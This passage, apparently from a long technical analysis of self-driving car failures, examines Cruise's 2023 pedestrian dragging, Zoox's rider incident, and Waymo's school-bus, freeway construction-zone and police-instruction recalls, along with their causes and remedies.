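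By then the software had placed the impact on the wrong side of the car, failed to register the person underneath, wrongly reported that the car was not yet in the outermost lane, and attributed the slipping wheel to a mechanical fault. A better view of the road ahead would not have corrected any of these errors about the car's own state. Developers usually describe perception as finding objects around the vehicle, but whether the vehicle can safely move also depends on what is beneath it and what is touching its body.

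Much of this fits Madala and Do's class of unknown knowns, because the car had information it could have used to infer where the pedestrian was, but did not use it. Her legs may have been closer to an unknown unknown, even though the camera recorded them clearly. Koopman writes that the software had apparently not been trained on pictures of legs protruding from under the car.

It is also unclear whether correct outputs from the learned components would have kept the car still. An accurate position just before the impact should have led to a frontal classification and an emergency stop. But most of the woman was hidden from the lidars, so a tracker could have done its task well and still reported only a leg beside the car. Identifying the legs correctly after the collision would have been too late to change where the subsystem placed the impact. Cruise has not said whether any other software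 would have used that information to prevent the pullover.

### What a driver would infer

Exponent states that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The driver would have seen the woman land in front of the car, felt a bump, and then seen nobody on the road ahead. That would be enough for the driver to suspect that she was underneath and get out to look, even without seeing her there.

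A computer can make a similar inference if it keeps a record of the person after losing sight of her. The Cruise software last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and the car first stopped 1.78 seconds after it. Even a healthy person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 3 metres in those 2.1 seconds, so she had to be close to the path the car had just taken, unless the car had carried her along. If the sensors found nobody in front of the car, beside it or behind it, the software could infer that she was most likely underneath, even without recognising her legs.

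Koopman describes the car's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" the pedestrian. He argues that the car had enough recent information to work out that a pedestrian had probably been hit and then dropped from its tracking, and that this alone should have prevented it from moving again without approval from remote staff. More generally, he proposes that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it.

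Koopman's rule that a car must account for everyone before moving applies only after a collision, which is rare. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that closed the regulator's investigation, counts only five collisions with pedestrians in the incident data that Cruise supplied. In ordinary traffic, such a rule might keep a car from ever getting through a busy crossing, because trackers often lose pedestrians behind parked vans and in crowds. A few unnecessary waits after collisions would do little harm compared with unnecessary braking in ordinary traffic.

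Exponent is less critical of the car's behaviour in the seconds before the impact. It estimates that drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus just over a second of braking, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman objects that the standard of comparison keeps changing. Exponent accepts that the car could accelerate towards a pedestrian because its forecast was precise, but excuses its late response because a human could not have reacted in time. Human reaction time is a weak defence for a slow response if a company justifies driverless cars partly by their fast reactions.

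If the car had waited for remote assistance, a person could have made the inference. The car requested help but moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could answer. Remote staff were connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator reported that "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts with the operators.

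Remote staff might still have made the wrong decision. Cruise first graded the crash as minor because its remote assistance team had described it as a "minor collision". A requirement to wait therefore also needs clear instructions for staff, such as keeping the car still until somebody at the scene has checked underneath it. Koopman also argues that a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging by shutting down the automated driving system.

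### What Cruise changed

Cruise did not point out the dragging when it briefed state and federal regulators the day after the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless service on 26 October. In November it recalled 950 units of its driving software, with affected versions dating back to October 2021.

Cruise's remedy was to update the Collision Detection Subsystem. In the recall report, Cruise states that a car with the update would have stayed stopped in the circumstances of 2 October. It had already installed the update in its human-supervised test cars and planned to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

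Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an earlier and fuller version of the same filing, calls the crash a "singular incident", but its own estimate implies that similar crashes could happen again. After three weeks of simulations and a review of past driving data, the company concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles if the subsystem was left unchanged. The estimate is very uncertain, but for 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day, it would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

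The update clearly addresses the collision Cruise describes, in which a car hits a pedestrian lying low in its path and records a side impact. Neither filing explains whether the new software does more than identify low frontal impacts more accurately. If that is all it does, the car could still run over someone who falls beside a rear wheel while it is pulling to the side of the road. The update would protect that person too if it keeps the car still whenever the other party's position is uncertain.

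The filings also do not mention correcting the map, changing the software to recognise legs under the car, or making the car slow down when a collision is imminent in the next lane. Cruise may have worked on some of these separately, but they were not part of the recall remedy. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased business operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads, so there will be no further road experience to show how well the update worked.

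A crash involving another company shows that the general problem extends beyond classifying the impact. On 8 May 2025, a person riding an electric scooter hit an unoccupied robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, at a San Francisco junction. heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* quotes the company's statement that the robotaxi was stationary and that the rider fell right next to it. The robotaxi then started moving but stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries.

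According to Zoox's recall report (2025), a vehicle that was stopped, moving at less than 0.5 metres per second or about to set off could resume travel without continuing to detect a person lying at certain places immediately beside it. The report does not mention a misclassified collision, and correctly identifying which side the scooter had hit would not have enabled the vehicle to detect such a person. Carscoops reports that Zoox paused its driverless operations after the crash for an internal review, during which it discovered the defect.

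Zoox updated the software in all 270 affected vehicles. According to Carrier Management (2025), the updated software tracks nearby pedestrians better and prevents the vehicle from moving when someone is close. This is broader than Cruise's stated remedy because it does not depend on the type of collision. It still depends on the vehicle detecting that someone is close, and Zoox has not said publicly whether the vehicle stays still after it loses track of a person who was beside it a moment earlier.

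## A stopped school bus taken for a vehicle being held up: Waymo, 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children in Austin and Atlanta. Some of the cars recognised the bus and stopped for it, but set off again while it was still signalling. A school bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Blad (2026) notes in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a signalling bus on a two-lane road without a median.

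### Which vehicle was waiting for which

Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation ADS. The software has features that keep a car from impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could infer that the car was holding up that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way.

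The courtesy is sensible in ordinary traffic. If a robotaxi stops in a narrow street to let a city bus through, and the bus driver is waiting for the robotaxi to move, both stay stuck until one of them goes.

If the software considers only positions and speeds, a stopped school bus looks much like a vehicle being held up. In both cases, two vehicles are stopped close together and the larger one will soon need to leave. But the car has stopped because the bus is letting children board, so software that treats the car as the cause of the bus's delay has cause and effect reversed. The flashing lights and stop arm distinguish the two situations, and a car that had stopped for them had evidently detected them.

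Waymo's cars had the courtesy features before 2025 but did not show this behaviour. According to Waymo, it appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The company does not describe the change. The new method may have been more likely to predict that a stationary bus was about to pull away. That prediction could even be correct, since a school bus seldom stays at a stop for long. If the bus had not yet moved, the courtesy feature could then have treated it as being held up.

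The updated software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on, which points to a second weakness in the earlier version. This order of priority probably predates the August release, but it did little harm while the software seldom inferred that the car was in a school bus's way. The table sets out the combinations.

| Prediction method | Courtesy can outrank the stop | The stop comes first |
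|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | The car stays, because the software seldom infers that it is in the way | The car stays |
| From the August release | The car may drive past the bus | The car stays |

The failure is hard to trace to a single faulty part. The new prediction method may have been better overall than the one it replaced, and the courtesy feature, where the failure appeared, had worked acceptably until engineers changed the prediction method.

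In some cases, the car would probably still have acted wrongly even if every learned component had given the right output. Suppose a city bus is queuing behind a Waymo car that has stopped for a school bus. The car really is holding up the city bus, and a perfect predictor would correctly infer that the city bus driver wants to go. The courtesy feature could still send the car past the children. If the software instead wrongly inferred that the school bus driver wanted to leave, a better forecast would have kept the car still, at least until that driver was ready to go.

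In Madala and Do's terms, the school bus was an unknown known for the vehicle, which had the information it needed, but another rule overrode it. The interaction was apparently an unknown unknown for the engineers until they found it in October.

### From the release to the recall

The dates below come from Waymo's report and from NHTSA's investigation, numbered PE25013.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
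| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars commit the violations behind 12 citations that the company links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
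| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo's monitoring detected the 22 September event, but the company recognised its significance only later. In October its engineers analysed why its cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause, and a fix followed quickly.

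The recall came later than the update. A week after Waymo had finished the update, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She also asked whether Waymo would stop operating while Austin's pupils were travelling to and from school, as the school district had requested. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. The company considered its recent updates sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

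Waymo reports no collisions related to the defect, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. Blad cites an estimate by state school-transport directors that drivers in the United States pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports NHTSA's count of 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses between 2014 and 2023. Even if all those deaths involved illegal passes, there would be about one death for every 12 million passes. Injuries are more common than deaths, but even careless drivers would be expected to make a few dozen illegal passes without a collision.

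The company also points out that a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid people. But a bus can hide children until they step out from in front of it. A double-parked SUV hid a girl in a similar way near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and a Waymo car hit her when she ran out from behind it. Waymo said, in a statement Blad quotes, that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. She had minor injuries. Fast detection probably prevented worse injuries, but a car that stays stopped for a school bus doesn't have to rely on it.

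### Violations that do not fit the explanation

The recall report covers one sequence, in which a car stops or slows for a school bus and then proceeds because the software infers that the car is in the bus's way. A car can pass a school bus for other reasons, and a new order of priority would not remove them.

The incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation may be an example. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that approached the right side of a bus from a side street on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its entire left side, passing children getting off, the bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking too close to the bus, and the extended stop arm.

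Waymo said that this car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. From the right-hand side, that is plausible for the stop arm, which is on the left. It may explain why the car set off. It explains less well why the car carried on once it had come round the front, where a school bus has red lights too. Either way, obscured signals are a different cause from misplaced courtesy. (The recall report's first known event also happened on 22 September, but that car slowed to 5 mph and the one in Atlanta stopped, so it is unclear whether they are the same.)

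The dates in Atlanta also fit poorly with Waymo's explanation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six incidents since May. If the first was in May, as the wording suggests, it happened about three months before the release that Waymo blames.

The Austin school district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that some cars treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign, stopping briefly and then going, while others did not stop at all. A camera on the bus would show the first pattern if a car took the bus for a vehicle being held up, but also if it confused the stop arm with a roadside sign. A car that did not stop could have taken the bus for a held-up vehicle only if it had at least begun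 to slow down.

#### Counting incidents in Austin

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD wrote that the company's cars had passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. The district complained that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

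These five cases are weak evidence against the remedy, because Waymo was installing it until 17 November and some cars may have been running the old software. But they show that the assurance was premature.

The district recorded another incident on 1 December and told Fox Business that it showed the programming changes had not resolved the issue (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). FOX 7 Austin lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. Blad reports that on 19 December a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus.

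That makes five incidents in the eight weeks after the update. Schools were probably closed for about three of those weeks, so there was roughly one incident per school week, compared with 1.5 before. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement", and the figures are consistent with that. But with so few incidents, a drop this large would happen about a quarter of the time even if the update had changed nothing. The figures also aren't adjusted for how many buses the cars met.

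### A remote assistant answers "No"

The cause of the 12 January incident had no obvious connection to courtesy. The NTSB reconstructs the incident from video in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

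The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind the Waymo car followed.

The car stopped and asked a person for help, as a vehicle facing a known unknown should. After the person answered, the car moved, turning a safe stop into a violation. NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account leaves open how the software weighs an answer against what the car itself detects. The answer almost certainly played a part, because the car waited for it before moving.

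The assistant's reason for answering "No" is not public. The question's wording may have contributed, since it asks two things at once. Someone would answer "No" if they weren't sure the vehicle was a school bus or if they thought its lights were off. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a poor video connection could show them dark for longer than they were. Neither possibility would explain missing two extended stop arms.

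Other drivers may have misled the assistant too. Four vehicles had passed the bus by the time the answer arrived, as one would expect if its signals were off. Traffic driving through shallow water in Austin was good evidence that the road was passable, but the drivers passing the bus were breaking the law, as people often do, so their passing was not good evidence that the signals were off.

#### How much one answer should count

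Asking a human seems like a strong safeguard because people are good at recognising school buses. But the value of an answer depends on what the car already has reason to believe. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90%, and assistants get such questions wrong one time in fifty. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.18

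or a probability of about 16%. These numbers are invented, and if the software started at 50% the result would be 2%. Either figure is high for a situation in which children may be about to cross and the alternative is to wait a little longer.

A more cautious design could keep the car stopped as soon as someone answered "Yes", but would release it after a "No" only if the car's own detectors no longer found an extended stop arm or a second person agreed. Asking separate questions about the vehicle and its signals would also make a mistaken answer easier to catch. With this design, a car might wait a long time behind a broken-down bus with its arm stuck out, holding up the traffic behind it. That seems tolerable, because such buses must be far rarer than buses picking up children.

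Remote assistance also helps only when a car requests it. According to Waymo's account of the recalled defect, the software had assigned a definite cause to the bus not moving, so it may have had no reason to request help. Waymo's recall report does not mention remote assistance. Fixing the order of priority therefore would not prevent a wrong answer from a remote assistant, and better training for assistants would not have stopped a car that never contacted them.

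Almost six weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025). In it, NHTSA told the company to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo accepts that its cars should have done better. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". He repeated the claim in January 2026, after further incidents, and added that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. Waymo also cites its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, but that rate covers all driving, so it is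 little evidence of how the cars behave around school buses.

The claim may well be true, given how often people pass buses. Austin's school district police had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds by mid-January, and Waymo received 24 of them, about one in 300. Its cars did better than average if they made up more than one in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin. Waymo's public statements do not give that share. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to check the claim.

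Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police department, acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that 24 violations were a "small drop in the bucket", but pointed out that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. On this view, Waymo's repeated citations set its fleet apart from human drivers, who learn from a fine.

The 98% is weak evidence that drivers learn from a citation. A person who passes one bus illegally may meet few others that semester, and drivers who had learned nothing would produce the same figure if each had only a 2% chance of another citation. The comparison with Waymo is also uneven, because a whole fleet meets far more buses than one commuter. But Waymo's cars share software, so the company can correct a defect in all of them within two weeks, whereas a fine paid by one motorist has no effect on the next. The district could therefore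 reasonably expect the violations to stop after Waymo said it had made the correction.

Vishay Nihalani, a product manager at Waymo, has made both arguments. He said that people should not "expect perfection", but also that "just operating safely isn't enough" and the cars had to follow the rules, Good Morning America reports.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The agency found that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. NHTSA says it also aims to identify what caused these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

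Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if the cars were passing buses less often, because the period after it was much longer. About nine weeks passed between mid-September 2025, when Waymo deployed the faulty release broadly, and the end of the update. Roughly 36 weeks of school followed before the query opened. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same frequency, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the update. NHTSA does not publish the totals, but if the true share were 55%, the weekly frequency would have fallen by around 70%.

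The size of the drop depends on when the later incidents happened. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If nearly all the later incidents had happened by the end of that month, they would fall within about 15 school weeks, and the same 55% would mean a drop of only about a quarter. This calculation is crude, because some of the earlier incidents predate September and the number of Waymo's cars on the road has changed. But it shows that everything NHTSA has published is consistent with the remedy being either quite effective or nearly useless.

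The lack of citations since March is decent evidence that the cars have improved, since it covers several months of school. Some violations may have been missed, because a citation requires a camera on the bus and a police decision. The period without citations began about four months after Waymo finished the update, so the update may not have been enough without later software or new instructions to remote assistants. Waymo's public statement does not specify what changed.

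Waymo has said it will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. A recall report describes one defect and one remedy with a completion date. If a later software change is the main reason Waymo's cars now stay stopped for school buses, the report filed in December 2025 does not describe that fix.

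## Roads under temporary control: closed lanes, police and dark traffic lights

Road crews and police officers can suspend the usual right of way for hours, using cones, portable signs and hand gestures that are not on any map. In 2026, Waymo filed three recall reports about cars that drove into closed freeway lanes or moved off against a police officer's instruction. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of its cars had the opposite problem and stood still at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out.

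### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones beside their lane and into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo lists these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. The thirteen events happened on three days, which suggests that one car after another misread the same few closures, as happened with the badly towed pickup in Phoenix in 2023.

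Waymo attributes the problem to the car failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. For Phoenix, Waymo mentions only the failure to recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it mentions both causes but doesn't state how many of the seven cars each one applies to.

A ramp-closure sign is a single object with a fixed meaning, so a component that reads signs should be able to find it. Because the Phoenix closures were planned, Waymo could also have learned of them in advance and routed its cars elsewhere. A row of cones is harder to interpret. Cones on a fast road often stand 15 metres or more apart, so a car can drive between two of them without touching either. Even if a detector found every cone, a planner that treated them as separate obstacles could still plan a path through the gaps. Some part of the software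 has to interpret the row as a boundary. Waymo does not explain whether its cars missed the cones or failed to recognise that they marked one.

The wrong priority is a different weakness, and the trade-off resembles the one for poles and flood water. Suppose a truck begins to drift towards the car, and the only empty space is behind the cones. Let *p* be the probability that the software assigns to the lane being closed, *W* the penalty for entering a closed lane, and *R* the expected harm from staying beside the truck. The car moves into the closed lane when

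*p* × *W* < *R*

The table uses invented values, with *R* set at 12.

| *p* | *W* | *p* × *W* | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Enters | Recognition |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Enters | Priority |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | Enters | Either or both |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Stays out | None |

The row with *p* at 0.5 may explain Waymo's "and/or". Raising either *p* to 0.9 or *W* to 100 would have kept that car out, so it makes little sense to ask whether the low *p* or the low *W* caused it to enter.

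An infinite penalty for entering a closed lane would be wrong, since entering an empty one is better than being crushed by a truck. But a driver who swerved behind the cones to avoid a truck would then brake. Waymo's description of the defect includes driving "at speed" in the construction zone, which is a separate error from entering it. A closed lane has no traffic, and on an ordinary freeway an empty lane is a good reason to keep up speed or accelerate.

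A passenger's account fits this. Elliot Slade said his Waymo car "sped up" as the lanes merged near a construction zone in May, despite signs, lights and police in the distance, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He posted about the ride on 19 May, so his car was probably one of the seven. This is one frightened passenger's account, and Waymo has not published the car's speed.

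### The update of June 2026

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. It restricted freeway driving again after 18 May and began installing new software on 16 June. In its first recall report, filed with NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols", but the amended report of 2 July is more specific.

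Waymo says the new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, without requiring certain recognition. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop from 65 mph, but about 21 metres from 25 mph. A car that has wrongly entered a work area is therefore much less dangerous if even a low-confidence detection slows it down.

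Outside the cars' software, Waymo improved how it identifies planned construction zones in advance and expanded what remote assistance can do once a car has entered one. A car inside a closure has no obviously safe next move, because stopping leaves it in the path of construction trucks and leaving means crossing the cones again into fast traffic.

Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Riders regained freeway access on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the updates included "advanced scene recognition" and routing.

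### Eleven more entries and a ban

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo made a change meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

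California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles the next day. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". (The Burlingame cars presumably belong to the eight earlier incidents. The three cars of 9 November would then be a separate group.)

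The DMV also noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Before it lifts the ban, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

| Entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo's response |
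|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April: six cars in Phoenix | Restricts freeway driving until it has improved awareness of closures |
| 18 May: seven cars in the Bay Area | Restricts freeway driving again; updates the software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November: eight incidents | Tries to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November: three cars | Adds restrictions, then suspends all freeway rides |

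The ban applies only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. It kept testing on freeways with human specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed another recall report, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo was still working on the remedy, so it relied on keeping the cars off freeways, much as it had kept them away from flood-prone roads.

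Waymo had not announced a return to freeways by early December 2026. That month, FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reported that the cars were still off all US freeways except for testing with specialists.

### How much the June update achieved

The June update did not eliminate the defect, but it may have made entries rarer. Waymo lists thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The daily rates are similar, but a fair comparison requires freeway mileage, which Waymo has not published with these counts. The company added freeway rides in Austin in September. If its cars drove twice as many freeway miles per day in the autumn as in the spring, the rate per mile roughly halved.

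The absence of listed entries between late June and the end of September may also be a sign that the update worked, but the count may leave out earlier entries, because 1 October is a round date on which a company might begin a review. A later software release could also have undone part of the improvement, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. The November recall includes sixth-generation vehicles, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation. If the sixth-generation cars began driving on freeways between the two recalls, some of the new entries may be poor evidence of how well the update worked on the older cars.

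One part of the remedy probably failed more than the other. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]" and links it to the November filing. The description includes no other hazards. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filings, states that cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles had closed the lanes. This suggests that recognition remained the main weakness and that the closures were more varied than those in April and May.

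A fix for recognition can easily be too narrow. Engineers who add the Phoenix signs and the Bay Area cones to their training data and tests can show that the new software handles those closures, but they learn less about whether it can handle a lane blocked by a parked patrol car. A fix for priority generalises more easily, because one higher penalty applies to every closure the car recognises.

Waymo points out that none of the eleven later incidents led to a collision or injury, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if one entry in five ended in a collision, eleven entries would all avoid one about 9% of the time, and cars that follow each other into the same closure are not independent trials. The danger also falls largely on construction workers, who rely on the cones to keep traffic out and may have their backs to approaching cars.

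### A roadblock that moves

The 6 November incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco involved a traffic break, which closes a freeway without cones or signs. A police car joins the freeway, turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police usually do this to open a gap in the traffic so that a crew farther along can remove debris or clear a crash.

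If police hold traffic to 30 mph for two miles on a road where it normally moves at 60, the drivers behind them take four minutes instead of two. This gives the crew at the end about two minutes of empty road. A car that passes the police at 60 mph arrives during those two minutes, when the crew expects no traffic.

The Waymo car tried to pass. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo has not explained why the car tried to overtake. The simplest explanation is that its software treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle that kept changing lanes. The software may instead have misapplied the rule that drivers must move over or slow down for a stationary police car with flashing lights.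 If it applied this rule to a moving patrol car, it could try to change lanes when it should stay behind.

As with the truck carrying traffic lights, every object in the scene was familiar, but the autonomous vehicle had no way to represent the patrol car's weaving as an order to every driver behind it. Recognizing the patrol car better might not have helped, and predicting its weaving more accurately could even have made overtaking easier by showing where the next gap would open.

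Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can take place miles before the work it protects. The car on Interstate 280 may therefore have had a suitable response in its software that wasn't triggered because the car hadn't detected a possible construction zone.

When Hogan first encountered a traffic break, he did not know what it was. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because an officer swerving across the road with lights on probably did not want to be passed. He argues that driving is social behaviour as much as a set of rules, and that each such situation will have to be solved as it comes up. His own experience gives some reason to doubt the second claim, since he did the right thing by following a general rule that was not written for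 traffic breaks. Engineers could give a vehicle a similar rule, such as never overtaking a moving police vehicle that has its lights on and is crossing lanes. The drawback would be small, since the car would only occasionally follow a patrol car for longer than necessary.

### An instruction lost behind passing traffic

On the same day as the freeway report, Waymo filed recall report 26E087, about junctions where a person directs traffic. The recall follows a crash on 8 May 2026. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car-news site AutoSpies, describes the crash. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. When the junction appeared clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

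Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA of what is probably the same crash, in Austin at 10:01 a.m. The day is redacted, so the match is an inference from the month and the circumstances. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, and the other car had entered the junction at an officer's direction. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars were towed.

In the recall, Waymo found that its software did not adequately maintain an instruction while the person who had given it was temporarily hidden, according to Tiền Phong. In the crash report, Waymo mentions neither the order to stop nor the loss of the officer from view. It states only that its car stopped and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". A reader who had only that report might instead conclude that the car had failed to detect the officer or misjudged a gap in the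 traffic.

The car had recognised the gesture and stopped. When other vehicles hid the officer, a detector designed to report visible officers was correct to report none. The software then apparently treated the instruction to stop as no longer in force and applied the ordinary rule for a clear junction. The car could therefore have moved off even if every learned component had given the right output.

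To retain an instruction, the software needs a rule for updating it:

instruction now = the officer's current gesture, if the officer is visible

instruction now = the previous instruction, if something blocks the view

A bus 12 metres long that passes at 5 metres per second hides an officer for at least 2.4 seconds. A tracker that deletes an object after one second without a detection would delete the officer. That might be reasonable for a pedestrian who has walked behind a building, but the vehicle should retain an officer's instruction after the track is deleted, because the instruction remains in force wherever the officer is standing.

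An officer's order to stop remains in force until the officer gives another signal or stops directing traffic, so remembering it differs from remembering a moving object. When Cruise's software forecast the movement of the hidden front of a bus, the forecast became less reliable every second because the bus could brake.

A car told to stop by a police officer would stay at the junction after the officer had left if it retained the instruction indefinitely. The software therefore has to distinguish a blocked view from a clear view with no officer in it. Only the clear view is evidence that the instruction has lapsed, and even then the officer may have walked to the other side of the junction, so it would be sensible for the car to wait a few more seconds or request remote assistance.

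The officer's instruction mattered more than usual in this crash because the Waymo car could not detect the other vehicle behind the obstruction until late. The police had waved that vehicle through and knew it was coming. When the software dropped the instruction, it discarded its only evidence that the junction was not clear.

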